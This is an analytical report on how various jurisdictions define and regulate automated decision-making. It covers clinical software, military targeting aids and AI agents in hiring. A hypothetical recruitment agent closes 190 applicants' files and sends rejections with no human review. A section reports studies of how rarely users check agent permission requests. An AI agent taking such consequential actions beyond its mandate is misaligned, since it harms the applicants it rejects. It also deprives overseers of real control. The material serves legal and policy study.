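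iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports 834 requests for internal review of the aged care tool's decisions. Without knowing how many of those requests succeeded, it is hard to judge how often the tool is wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman is investigating, a step welcomed in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*.

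The Senate passed a bill under which the tool would have to "support, not replace, professional judgement". According to Aged Care Insite, the bill then stalled in the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. The argument for a binding tool is that two people with the same needs should not get different budgets because they met different assessors. But that consistency is worth much less if the questionnaire misses something important about one of them, and the assessor is the person most likely to notice.

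Australia has no general law on automated government decisions, although a royal commission recommended one in 2023 after an unlawful automated debt scheme known as Robodebt. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a consultation that closed in January 2025. In September 2026 an independent member of parliament introduced a private bill, which Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes. The bill would let humans override computer-generated decisions, but the government is unlikely to support it because it is developing its own safeguards, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

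For now, people may struggle even to find out which agencies automate decisions. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, examined 23 agencies with statutory authority to do this (*Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper*, 2026). Only 17% disclosed automated decision-making in the information they must publish about their operations. For 74%, the regulator could not tell from that information or from outside sources whether they used it.

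Australia's new privacy duty should help a little once it begins on 10 December, but the regulator is still working out how closely a program must be related to a decision for the duty to cover it. One of the regulator's examples, described in Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision making*, is a chatbot that summarises candidates and recommends whether they are eligible, while staff always make the final decision.

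### Chinook and Canada's directive

Canada's federal government uses a much wider definition. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers. Before using such a system in an administrative decision about someone, a department must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. The directive therefore still applies when a human is involved in the decision.

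Someone still has to decide whether a tool falls under a definition that broad. In 2018, Canada's immigration department began using Chinook, a tool it built on Microsoft Excel, for applications to visit, study or work. Chinook takes data from the main case system and shows applications in rows so an officer can work through many quickly. It can also generate refusal notes from standard wording. The department maintains that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions, and it did not treat the tool as an automated decision system under the directive.

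The department has a point, because some tools that assist officials, such as filing cabinets, don't need an algorithmic impact assessment. But Chinook does somewhat more than a filing cabinet. Its layout affects which facts an officer sees first, and its ready-made reasons can make a refusal quicker to write. An impact assessment is supposed to examine empirical questions such as whether these features change outcomes.

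In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian citizen challenged an officer's refusal of a work permit in the Federal Court, partly because of Chinook. Justice Henry Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, which the department does not concede. But he held that this was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. He said the court's task was to judge whether the decision was fair and reasonable, and that doing otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

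This rule is sound for a single file, because an applicant who receives unreasonable reasons can win whether or not the officer used software. But a court that reviews one refusal cannot see whether a tool has pushed thousands of officers' decisions in the same direction. The directive's impact assessment can be used to look for that pattern. An applicant whose case went through Chinook had neither kind of scrutiny, because the department thought the tool too modest for the directive and the court thought it irrelevant to the ruling.

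### The American "principal basis" test

The US federal government takes a position between these two. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum classifies an AI use as "high-impact" when the output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it.

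An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and give the people it affects a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt these practices. Agencies must presume that listed uses are high-impact, but they can document why a particular system does not meet the definition.

Suppose a benefits officer reads a claimant's file alongside an AI estimate of how likely the claim is to be fraudulent. In Canada, the directive should apply because the estimate assists the officer's judgement. In the US, the agency can argue that the file was the principal basis for the decision and the estimate was only one input. The wording "a principal basis" makes that argument harder to sustain, because a decision can have more than one. But the agency itself first decides whether the estimate was a principal basis, and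 the claimant may never learn that there was an estimate to challenge.

The narrower American test is more practical for agencies with limited staff for testing and monitoring, because a definition that covered every tool an official consults could spread those staff too thinly to give any system proper attention. The test works less well for a score that carries little weight but decides close cases, such as the 30-point AI score in the Colorado example. An agency that looks at the average file would probably conclude that such a score was not a principal basis for the decision. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, so it does not cover most military advice.

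### Software that advises doctors

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must use medical information to give a health professional support or recommendations, and it must not analyse medical images or signals from devices and tests. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on it.

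Those last words refer to the developer's intention. The software does not become a device just because a busy doctor accepts every suggestion without review. The exemption depends on whether review is possible, while the European tests for solely automated decisions depend on whether someone carried it out. The difference could be large, given how closely participants in the American hiring experiment followed biased advice.

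The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted the exemption strictly in its 2022 guidance and loosened that interpretation in January 2026. The 2022 guidance excluded software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Software for urgent decisions remains outside the exemption because clinicians have no time to review the basis for its recommendations.

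The EU regulates this kind of advice under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information used to make diagnostic or therapeutic decisions belongs at least in class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, and an outside body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The rule applies even if a doctor can review the basis for the software's advice. In 2017, under the older rules, the Court of Justice held that a program that checks a patient's prescriptions for dangerous interactions and excessive doses can be a medical device even though it never acts on the body.

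| Software | US exemption | EU medical device rules |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests treatments for a recorded diagnosis and shows the guideline behind each | Available | Apply, class IIa or higher |
| Gives the same suggestions directly to patients | Unavailable | Apply, class IIa or higher |
| Warns that a hospital patient may soon develop sepsis | Unavailable, because the decision is urgent | Apply, probably in a higher class |
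| Looks for tumours in a scan | Unavailable, because it analyses an image | Apply, probably in a higher class |
| Stores and retrieves patient records | Not needed, because it is not a device | Do not apply |

The first row shows the clearest gap between the two definitions. A hospital in Ohio can use the software even if no regulator or outside body has examined it, but a hospital in Lyon cannot. The Ohio patient can sue a negligent doctor, but the doctor sees too few patients with each condition to realistically measure the software's error rate.

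The American line treats this kind of software like a textbook. Nobody licenses textbooks, and a doctor who follows a bad one is responsible. Developers can also update guideline software faster when they don't need a regulator's approval, which helps patients if the new guideline is better. The comparison works well when a recommendation comes with a short chain of reasons that a doctor can follow. It works less well when a language model reads a long record and cites a correct guideline. The doctor can check the citation, but has to read the record to find out whether the model overlooked a kidney problem on page 40, and the software was supposed to save the doctor that reading.

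Hospitals have relied on clinical advice that no regulator had reviewed. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a warning tool from the records company Epic that hundreds of American hospitals used. In 38,455 hospital stays at one Michigan health system, the tool missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic disputed the study's method, and the results may not apply to other health systems. The FDA's 2022 guidance made clear that the agency regards time-critical predictions like this as medical devices.

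The EU's approach has drawbacks too. Outside assessment is slow and expensive, especially for small developers, and some useful software never reaches hospitals. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the device rules that would put more software in lower risk classes. American law, by contrast, has become slightly stricter on discrimination. Since May 2025, a federal rule has required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination resulting from tools that "support clinical decision-making", whether or not the FDA regulates them.

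### Weapons that select and systems that propose

Under US military rules, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who selects the target. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is "semi-autonomous" and usually does not need this review, even if its software finds possible targets and shows them to the operator.

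A system that only proposes targets is even further from the definition, because it isn't a weapon. The US uses a broader term, military AI, in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which dozens of other states have endorsed. The term includes "not only weapons but also decision support systems". Endorsing states agree to test such systems and train the people who use them, but the declaration is voluntary.

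There are serious arguments for distinguishing software that selects targets from software that proposes them. A machine that kills without anyone's approval raises a distinct moral problem, and a treaty or directive about it needs a clear scope. Military staffs use software for maps, weather, logistics and intelligence, all of which affects where bombs fall, so a definition that covered everything that influences a strike would cover most of the software at headquarters. The laws of war also bind whoever approves an attack, and commanders must do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, even when software has proposed it.

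The value of a person's approval depends partly on how much time they have to decide. Maven, a targeting system that the company Palantir built for the US military, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, marks possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, examines its use by an American army corps. With Maven, about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps aimed to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, they would have 72 seconds for each decision.

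In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the magazine, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who must verify targets independently. In both accounts a person approved the strikes, so neither account describes an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

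### Maven in the Iran war

The US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. That pace alone does not show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets, because many teams can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets months earlier.

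One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press accounts based on US officials attribute the strike to old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so these explanations remain unconfirmed. Palantir says there is no evidence against its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven was reportedly running Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike.

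The legal position is the same whichever account is right. Suppose an inquiry found that software had proposed the school as a target from old images and that an officer had approved it within a minute. The software would still not meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person had selected the target. The officer might have broken the duty to verify the target. But that duty applies to one attack at a time, much as a Canadian court reviews one refusal at a time. It would not have required anyone to test beforehand how often the software relied on outdated images.

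States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that this can include decision-support systems, because they shape how an army attacks. States that have joined disagree on whether such software counts. The US has not joined the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

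### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Since 2023 an expert group has had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any participating state can block a text.

The group's 2025 working text described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Software that only gives an officer a list of targets does not meet this description because it does not engage them, even if the list is long and the officer reviews it only briefly. The draft's requirements for human judgement and control would apply only to systems that meet the description.

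Some governments and campaigners want negotiators to also cover systems that propose targets. Others fear that widening the subject would delay an agreement that is already difficult to reach, and a state that relies on these systems has an obvious reason to oppose including them. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly opened a separate discussion of military AI and asked governments for their views, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons. Decision support now comes up mostly in that discussion, which has no mandate to write binding rules.

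## When an agent's small steps add up to a decision

In the UN's working text on autonomous weapons, one definition covers both choosing a target and attacking it. Laws on automated decisions are mostly written for a simpler case, in which a program produces one output and somebody uses it. They are harder to apply to an agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as searching, sending messages or making payments. An agent may take dozens of steps between the instruction and the result, most of which look like routine office work.

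Suppose the employer with 200 applicants gives an agent access to its email, calendar and applicant database and tells it to fill ten interview slots. The agent collects the applications, summarises each one and sorts them into strong, possible and weak. It offers slots to ten people from the strong group, closes the other 190 files and sends those applicants a rejection. The recruiter then finds ten interviews in the calendar.

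The 190 people whose files the agent closed have lost something. But the agent's log shows a search, some summaries, some sorting, ten invitations and the file closures. Colorado's act excludes several of these tasks by name.

### Five steps in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly put exclusions into the act's definitions of automated decision-making technology (ADMT), "consequential decision" and "materially influence". Some of these exclusions do not apply if the step materially influences the outcome, such as who gets a job, but others have no such condition.

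| Agent's step | Exclusions that lapse on material influence | Exclusions without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Collects applications | Data-processing functions | Search; spam filtering |
| Summarises them | Summarising for human review, if the system produces an inference | Tools that an individual uses solely to summarise for human review |
| Sorts them | Administrative routing; organising for human review, if the system produces a classification | Tools that an individual uses solely to organise or route information for human review |
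| Offers interview slots | Routine scheduling | Clerical uses |
| Closes the other files | Communication of decisions; workflow management | Clerical uses |

Scheduling is fairly easy to classify. If a recruiter has picked ten people and the agent only finds times that suit them, the agent is doing routine scheduling. If the agent picks the ten, it selects candidates by inviting them, and the scheduling exclusion no longer applies. The act also defines a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action", so a rejected applicant doesn't have to find the exact moment in the log when a decision occurred.

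Under the act, "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" never count as material influence. Closing a file takes little thought, so an employer could call it clerical regardless of the effect on the applicant. That reading would make the condition on scheduling and routing almost pointless, because those tasks are clerical in the same sense. A court would probably consider the consequence rather than the effort, but the wording doesn't rule out the employer's reading.

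The exclusion for summarising tools has no condition about influence, but it fits an agent badly. It covers only tools that "an individual" uses for human review, and here the agent runs the summariser and relies on the summaries itself.

Applicants could most easily be missed at the collection stage. Suppose the agent searches the inbox for attached CVs and misses 11 people who pasted theirs into the email. The employer could argue that this was "search", which the act excludes outright. The word appears beside advertising and content moderation, so legislators were probably thinking of search engines, but they did not limit the exclusion to them. An even clearer exclusion covers a spam filter that catches an application. These 11 people are worse off than the other rejected applicants because nobody at the company knows they applied, so nobody will send them a notice.

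Taken as a whole, the chain should still fall under the act. The agent's classification determined who got an interview, and the employer has no independent human review to cite in rebuttal. The answer is less clear when the summariser, sorter and scheduler come from three companies, because the act does not settle whether linked tools are one technology or three. A rejected applicant can ask for the name, version and developer of the ADMT, and the employer might name only the sorter.

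Under the act, a company that designs a component for use in covered ADMT counts as a developer. It doesn't count as one if someone else builds the component into such a system without the company's actual knowledge. This exception should rarely apply with ordinary software, but it could apply often with agents that select their own tools in the middle of a task.

Testing steps one at a time can also hide an effect that builds up. Suppose a woman is 6% less likely than an equally qualified man to pass each of the first four steps. An employer could call each difference trivial. But after four steps she is about 22% less likely to get an interview, because 0.94 to the fourth power is about 0.78. A long-standing rule of thumb in American employment law treats a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as a sign of possible discrimination.

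### Linked systems in the EU draft

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat several AI systems as a single system where they work together and their "joint outputs materially influence an individual decision". The same applies to agents that work through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Under the draft, a developer that configures a summariser, a sorter and a scheduler to work together on recruitment cannot avoid the high-risk rules by presenting them as three harmless products.

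Joint assessment changes little for the employer's agent, because sorting applicants by merit is profiling, and a system that profiles people can't use the AI Act's exemption for minor tasks. It matters more when no single part of a system evaluates anyone. One tool might extract years of experience from each CV, another might calculate travel time, and a third might check who is free on Tuesday. Each tool provides only a fact, but if an agent then invites only people with five years' experience who live within an hour and are free on Tuesday, the combination has rejected everyone else.

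The draft exempts procedural or preparatory parts that are "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and do not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" the examination of a person's case. A calendar tool that finds times for people a recruiter has already chosen should qualify, but the summariser should not, because the agent sorts applicants by what the summaries contain.

A file converter is harder to classify. The Commission accepts elsewhere in the draft that converting the format of job applications can be merely preparatory. But the converter feeds the summariser, which feeds the sorter, so on a literal reading almost everything upstream loses the exemption. A more sensible test would be whether a part could change what the next part concludes. A converter would then keep the exemption if it worked properly, but not if it dropped the second page of every CV.

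Another, stricter passage in the draft denies the exemption to a system that belongs to "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", and does not repeat the exception for separable parts. Read alone, it could make the calendar tool high-risk merely because an agent uses it. The Commission probably did not intend this, and it could easily fix the problem in the final version.

Joint assessment also requires someone to decide where the joint system ends. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries at deployment, fairly stable risks and neatly divided responsibilities. Agents fit none of these assumptions well. The employer's agent might sort applications by summary one week and, to save time, discard every application without a covering letter the next. A developer that classified the product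 before selling it may not have foreseen that step.

### Several stages under Article 22

No recruiter is involved until Monday, so the agent's 190 rejections look like solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Cases where a person gets involved partway through are harder. Suppose the agent marks 30 people as strong, and the recruiter reads their summaries and picks ten.

Binns and Veale analysed processes like this in 2021, before agents were common. They pointed out that a process can be fully automated for only some of the people in it, as this one was for the 170 people the recruiter never considered. They also noted the difficulty of identifying which step is the decision. Here, the agent may have decided when it marked someone weak, when it left them off the recruiter's list or when it closed the file. Davis and Schwemer quote Binns and Veale's view that there seemed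 to be "no easy answers to this quandary" in case law or official guidance.

Davis and Schwemer favour a broad meaning of "decision". Under the GDPR's preamble, a decision "may include a measure", which suggests that a preliminary step can qualify. The best objection, which they raise themselves, is that this could leave the word "solely" without effect, because almost every human decision now rests on some automated step. The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 took a middle position by counting a score as a decision only if somebody draws strongly on it.

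SCHUFA may not fully apply to an agent inside one organisation. The Court of Justice treated the credit agency's scoring as the decision partly because the lender could not explain the score. Here the employer runs every step, so it can hardly say that the explanation must come from someone else. A court could still treat the agent's sorting as the decision, but it would have less need to.

*Is That Your Final Decision?* also discusses whether an effect must occur or only be possible. If the agent marks an applicant weak on Friday and closes the file on Monday, nothing has happened to the applicant over the weekend, and the recruiter could still open the file. A law that covers possible effects could apply on Friday, when review would be most useful, while one that requires actual effects applies only once the rejection has gone out.

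Earlier automated steps can also rule out results before a person gets involved. The recruiter can disagree with the agent about any of the 30 but cannot choose one of the 11 people whose applications the agent never found. In a Jotwell review, Hildebrandt emphasises the related problem that Article 22 focuses on the last decision in a chain and neglects the earlier ones that shaped the options. An inspector who watched the recruiter choose ten people from the 30 might see only conscientious work.

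Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could extract clear, fair and consistent rules from Article 22 for many realistic processes. The AI Act's joint assessment avoids some of this difficulty because it covers the whole chain, so no one has to identify which step was the decision. But the duties that follow fall mainly on developers. Applicants' right to an explanation under Article 86 still requires a decision by the deployer, and an employer whose agent does everything might argue that it took no decision. That argument is unappealing, and Article 22 would probably cover the case, but the wording of Article 86 fits less well as automation increases.

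### One general-purpose agent under two laws

The employer may be using a general-purpose assistant it already pays for, rather than an agent designed for recruitment. Someone in the office may have told the assistant, which can read email, to sort out the interviews. The AI Act classifies systems by the purpose their developer intends, so a developer that never mentioned hiring might expect the high-risk rules not to apply.

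Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission looks at everything the developer publishes about the product, including instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. If these present the product as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help a developer whose examples or advertising promote the disclaimed use.

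Colorado's chatbot exclusion applies only if a usage policy prohibits the product's use in consequential decisions and no one markets or intends it for that use. The same agent can therefore be covered or excluded depending on what its developer has published.

| What the developer publishes | EU draft | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Presents the agent as useful for any office task and does not mention hiring | High-risk if hiring is a feasible and foreseeable use; the developer has the provider's duties | No exclusion; the employer owes notices, but the developer probably owes no documentation |
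| Forbids hiring decisions in its terms but advertises shortlisting | High-risk; the developer has the provider's duties | No exclusion; the employer owes notices and the developer owes documentation |
| Excludes hiring clearly in all its materials | Not high-risk as sold; an employer that uses it for hiring can become the provider | The employer's own intention should defeat the exclusion; it owes notices and the developer owes nothing |

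The two laws differ most in how they treat a developer that does not mention hiring. In the EU, that silence counts against the developer, because the developer knows what the agent can do. In Colorado, a developer is fairly safe saying nothing, since its duties cover only the uses it promoted or contracted for.

Some real policies fall between these rows. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment without human review. A policy like that allows hiring with a reviewer, so it would not meet Colorado's condition, which requires a prohibition. It also would not change the EU classification, because adding a reviewer does not alter a system's purpose.

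Colorado's exclusion may not fit agents. It describes technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to give them information, recommendations or other content. That covers a chat window, but an agent isn't communicating with consumers when it searches an employer's inbox and closes files in its database.

Scholars disagree about who should have the provider's duties in the EU. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for agents, gives the example of an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications. It assigns the duties to the agent's provider, which is right if the developer promoted the agent for hiring or never excluded that use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points to Article 25, under which a deployer takes over those duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. *Boiling the Frog* also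 suggests that the draft's approach to linked systems could make all general-purpose models high-risk. That suggestion seems to go too far, because the linked actions must serve an intended high-risk purpose.

If the developer has properly excluded hiring, the applicants' protection depends on the employer. As the new provider, the employer would have to test and document a system it did not build and cannot fully inspect. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing information gap between model developers, system developers and deployers. A company with 50 employees probably could not do this work, and may not realise that a request typed into an assistant has made it a provider. The Commission's passage on disclaimers covers how developers describe their products and does not require them to check whether customers comply.

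Colorado requires less of the employer, which has to give notices, explain the agent's role and perhaps arrange a review. Applicants get weaker protection on paper, but a small employer is much more likely to meet these requirements.

### Contracts that nobody read

Contract law has dealt with unreviewed machine actions for decades, and it mostly treats the lack of human review as irrelevant. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which Colorado and nearly every other American state have adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

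The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if that party knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected the action. The model law has legal force only where a country enacts it.

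Suppose the employer's agent also hires a freelance designer. It compares 13 quotes, accepts one for $4,000 and declines the others, and no employee reads any of the messages. The designer can probably hold the employer to the deal. Colorado's ADMT act seems to leave out independent contractors, so the other 12 designers get no notice or review under it. The EU draft would treat a tool for selecting self-employed people as high-risk, but not a tool that evaluates only their proposals and does not in practice select or exclude the people who submitted them.

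The laws differ for good reason. The designer may have turned down other work in reliance on the agent's message, so in contract law it matters only whose agent sent it. Laws on automated decisions govern how organisations treat people, and many of them require safeguards depending on how much of the decision a human made. But an employer will find it awkward to hold the designer to a contract that only its agent made while describing the agent's rejections as clerical steps rather than decisions.

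Attribution by itself would establish only that the employer had rejected the 190 applicants. They would still need another law to entitle them to reasons, a correction or reconsideration.

### How often people check

An employer could have the agent ask permission before each important action. Whether that counts as human involvement depends on how people respond to the requests. The most detailed published figures on this come from software development. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

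Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

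By the same figures, testers caught only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both checks would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. The testers were not protecting their own code, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic benefits commercially when its agent runs without interruptions. Neither fact easily explains why the testers' vigilance fell so much during a session.

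In August, Anthropic made the classifier the default check in Claude Code for several types of account, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. This probably makes computers safer, but it also has a legal side effect, because an employer whose agent runs this way can no longer say that a person approved each step. The classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. It might stop an agent from emailing 190 strangers, but Anthropic's description doesn't suggest that it checks whether the agent sorted them fairly.

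People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That may be a sensible way to supervise software, but in Baum and Laux's terms the user has changed from a gate into a switch, and decisions that someone only watches are still automated.

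Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and less often in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any later review in a customer's own systems. About half of the actions were in software engineering, so the study does not show how often recruiters check what an agent does to applicants. If recruiters refused permission as rarely as Claude Code users do, they would stop about six of the 190 closures.

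Users were much more likely to object when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Some of them surely rejected a plan as a matter of taste, not because they had found a mistake. Still, a recruiter who sees the sorting criteria and the full list of candidates the agent proposes to reject is more likely to notice a problem than one who clicks through 190 separate requests.

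In its January 2026 report on agentic AI, the ICO states that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they use agents. It expects agents to increase the number of automated decisions and warns against giving them overly broad purposes. "Fill ten interview slots" may be an example, since it sets a target without limiting how the agent treats the people it turns away.

Older guidance can also cover an agent without mentioning one. Under the ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, which predates the UK's 2025 act, employers must carry out a data protection impact assessment for solely or partly automated recruitment decisions. The employer would therefore need an assessment for the agent's whole chain of steps, no matter when the recruiter became involved. It would have to consider whether automation was necessary and whether a less intrusive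 method would work. But applicants don't normally see the assessment.

Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, also from January 2026, recommends that organisations set checkpoints at which a person must approve significant or irreversible actions. It also recommends auditing whether that approval works over time. An employer could do this by planting errors, such as adding a few strong candidates to the list of proposed rejections.

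## How organisations use the gaps

Singapore's advice to audit human approval is voluntary, and following it takes staff time. An organisation that would rather avoid regulation altogether can try to do so in four main ways. It can add a nominal reviewer, who approves the software's 190 rejections without opening the files. It can relabel the output as advice, so that a ranking becomes "insights" for a recruiter who supposedly decides. It can get the score from another company, so that each can say the other made the decision. Or it can lobby for a definition that excludes its software.

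A nominal reviewer, a new label or an outside vendor helps only the organisation that uses it, and a determined regulator can examine how the decisions are actually made. Lobbying changes the law for everyone, so organisations no longer need a workaround that a regulator could uncover. Lobbying is also a normal part of making rules, and businesses often know things about their software that legislators don't.

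Organisations do similar things for innocent reasons. They add reviewers to catch mistakes and buy scores because they can't build the software themselves. So an output may fall outside a law without anyone intending it.

### When a nominal reviewer is cheaper

The costs in this comparison are illustrative. Suppose staff cost $40 an hour, a nominal approval takes ten seconds and a careful reading takes ten minutes. Complying with the law costs $30,000 a year for audits, notices and legal advice, plus $1 per applicant for handling requests.

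| Applicants a year | Approve without reading | Read every file | Comply with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $22 | $1,333 | $30,200 |
| 5,000 | $556 | $33,333 | $35,000 |
| 50,000 | $5,556 | $333,333 | $80,000 |

A nominal reviewer is the cheapest option for any number of applicants. But a careful reviewer also costs less than compliance up to about 5,300 applicants a year, so a small employer can leave the law's scope honestly and still save money. With 50,000 applicants, careful review costs more than four times as much as compliance, so an employer has much more reason to fake the review.

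Using a nominal reviewer saves money only if the expected penalty (its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) is smaller than the saving. Fines under New York City's Local Law 144 go up to $1,500 a day, and *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. With a fine of that size, the employer with 5,000 applicants saves money only if its chance of paying is below about 6%, and the employer with 50,000 only if its chance is below about 14%.

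Colorado's penalties are up to $20,000 per violation, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a business 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, so an employer caught for the first time might pay nothing. The grace period does not cover knowing violations, but the attorney general would have to show that the employer knew its reviewer was not really reviewing.

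### New York's missing audits

Local Law 144 is a good place to look for avoidance because anyone can check whether an employer has published the required bias audit.

New York City narrowed the scope of its law on automated hiring tools before enforcing it. The first proposal would have required audits of most of these tools, according to the New York accountants' society (NYSSCPA, 2024). CIO Dive reported that the enforcing agency revised the proposal after each of two public hearings. The final rule covers a tool only if its output outweighs any other single factor or overrides the rest.

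Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, wrote that companies whose managers play the "predominant role" can properly say the law does not cover them. That is sound advice if the managers do play that role, but nobody outside the company can tell how much weight a manager gave to a score. Two employers using the same tool can also have different duties.

In September 2023, two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* finding published audit results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. Wright and colleagues then searched more systematically, training 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. Between October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each one's website and job listings. After verification and follow-up emails,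 the researchers had found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use a covered tool, might not know about the law or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted its audit somewhere obscure or sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit or notice cannot tell whether the law required one. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

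Of the 26 employers that answered the follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. The 23 knew about the law and had taken a position on it, so ignorance does not explain their silence. We cannot tell whether they were right without seeing how they hire.

One employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool. Others posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that carries the most weight in a decision.

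The clearest sign that companies deliberately withhold audits comes from interviews for a companion study, in which several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues suggest that companies do this to avoid lawsuits. The city's law sets no limit on how unequal a tool's results may be, but a bad result could help applicants or a federal agency bring a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fine. The published results fit this explanation. Of 386 measurements comparing groups' success rates, only nine fell below the four-fifths rule of thumb, although interviewed auditors said that many tools on the market fall below it. The students' search cannot show how many audits companies withheld.

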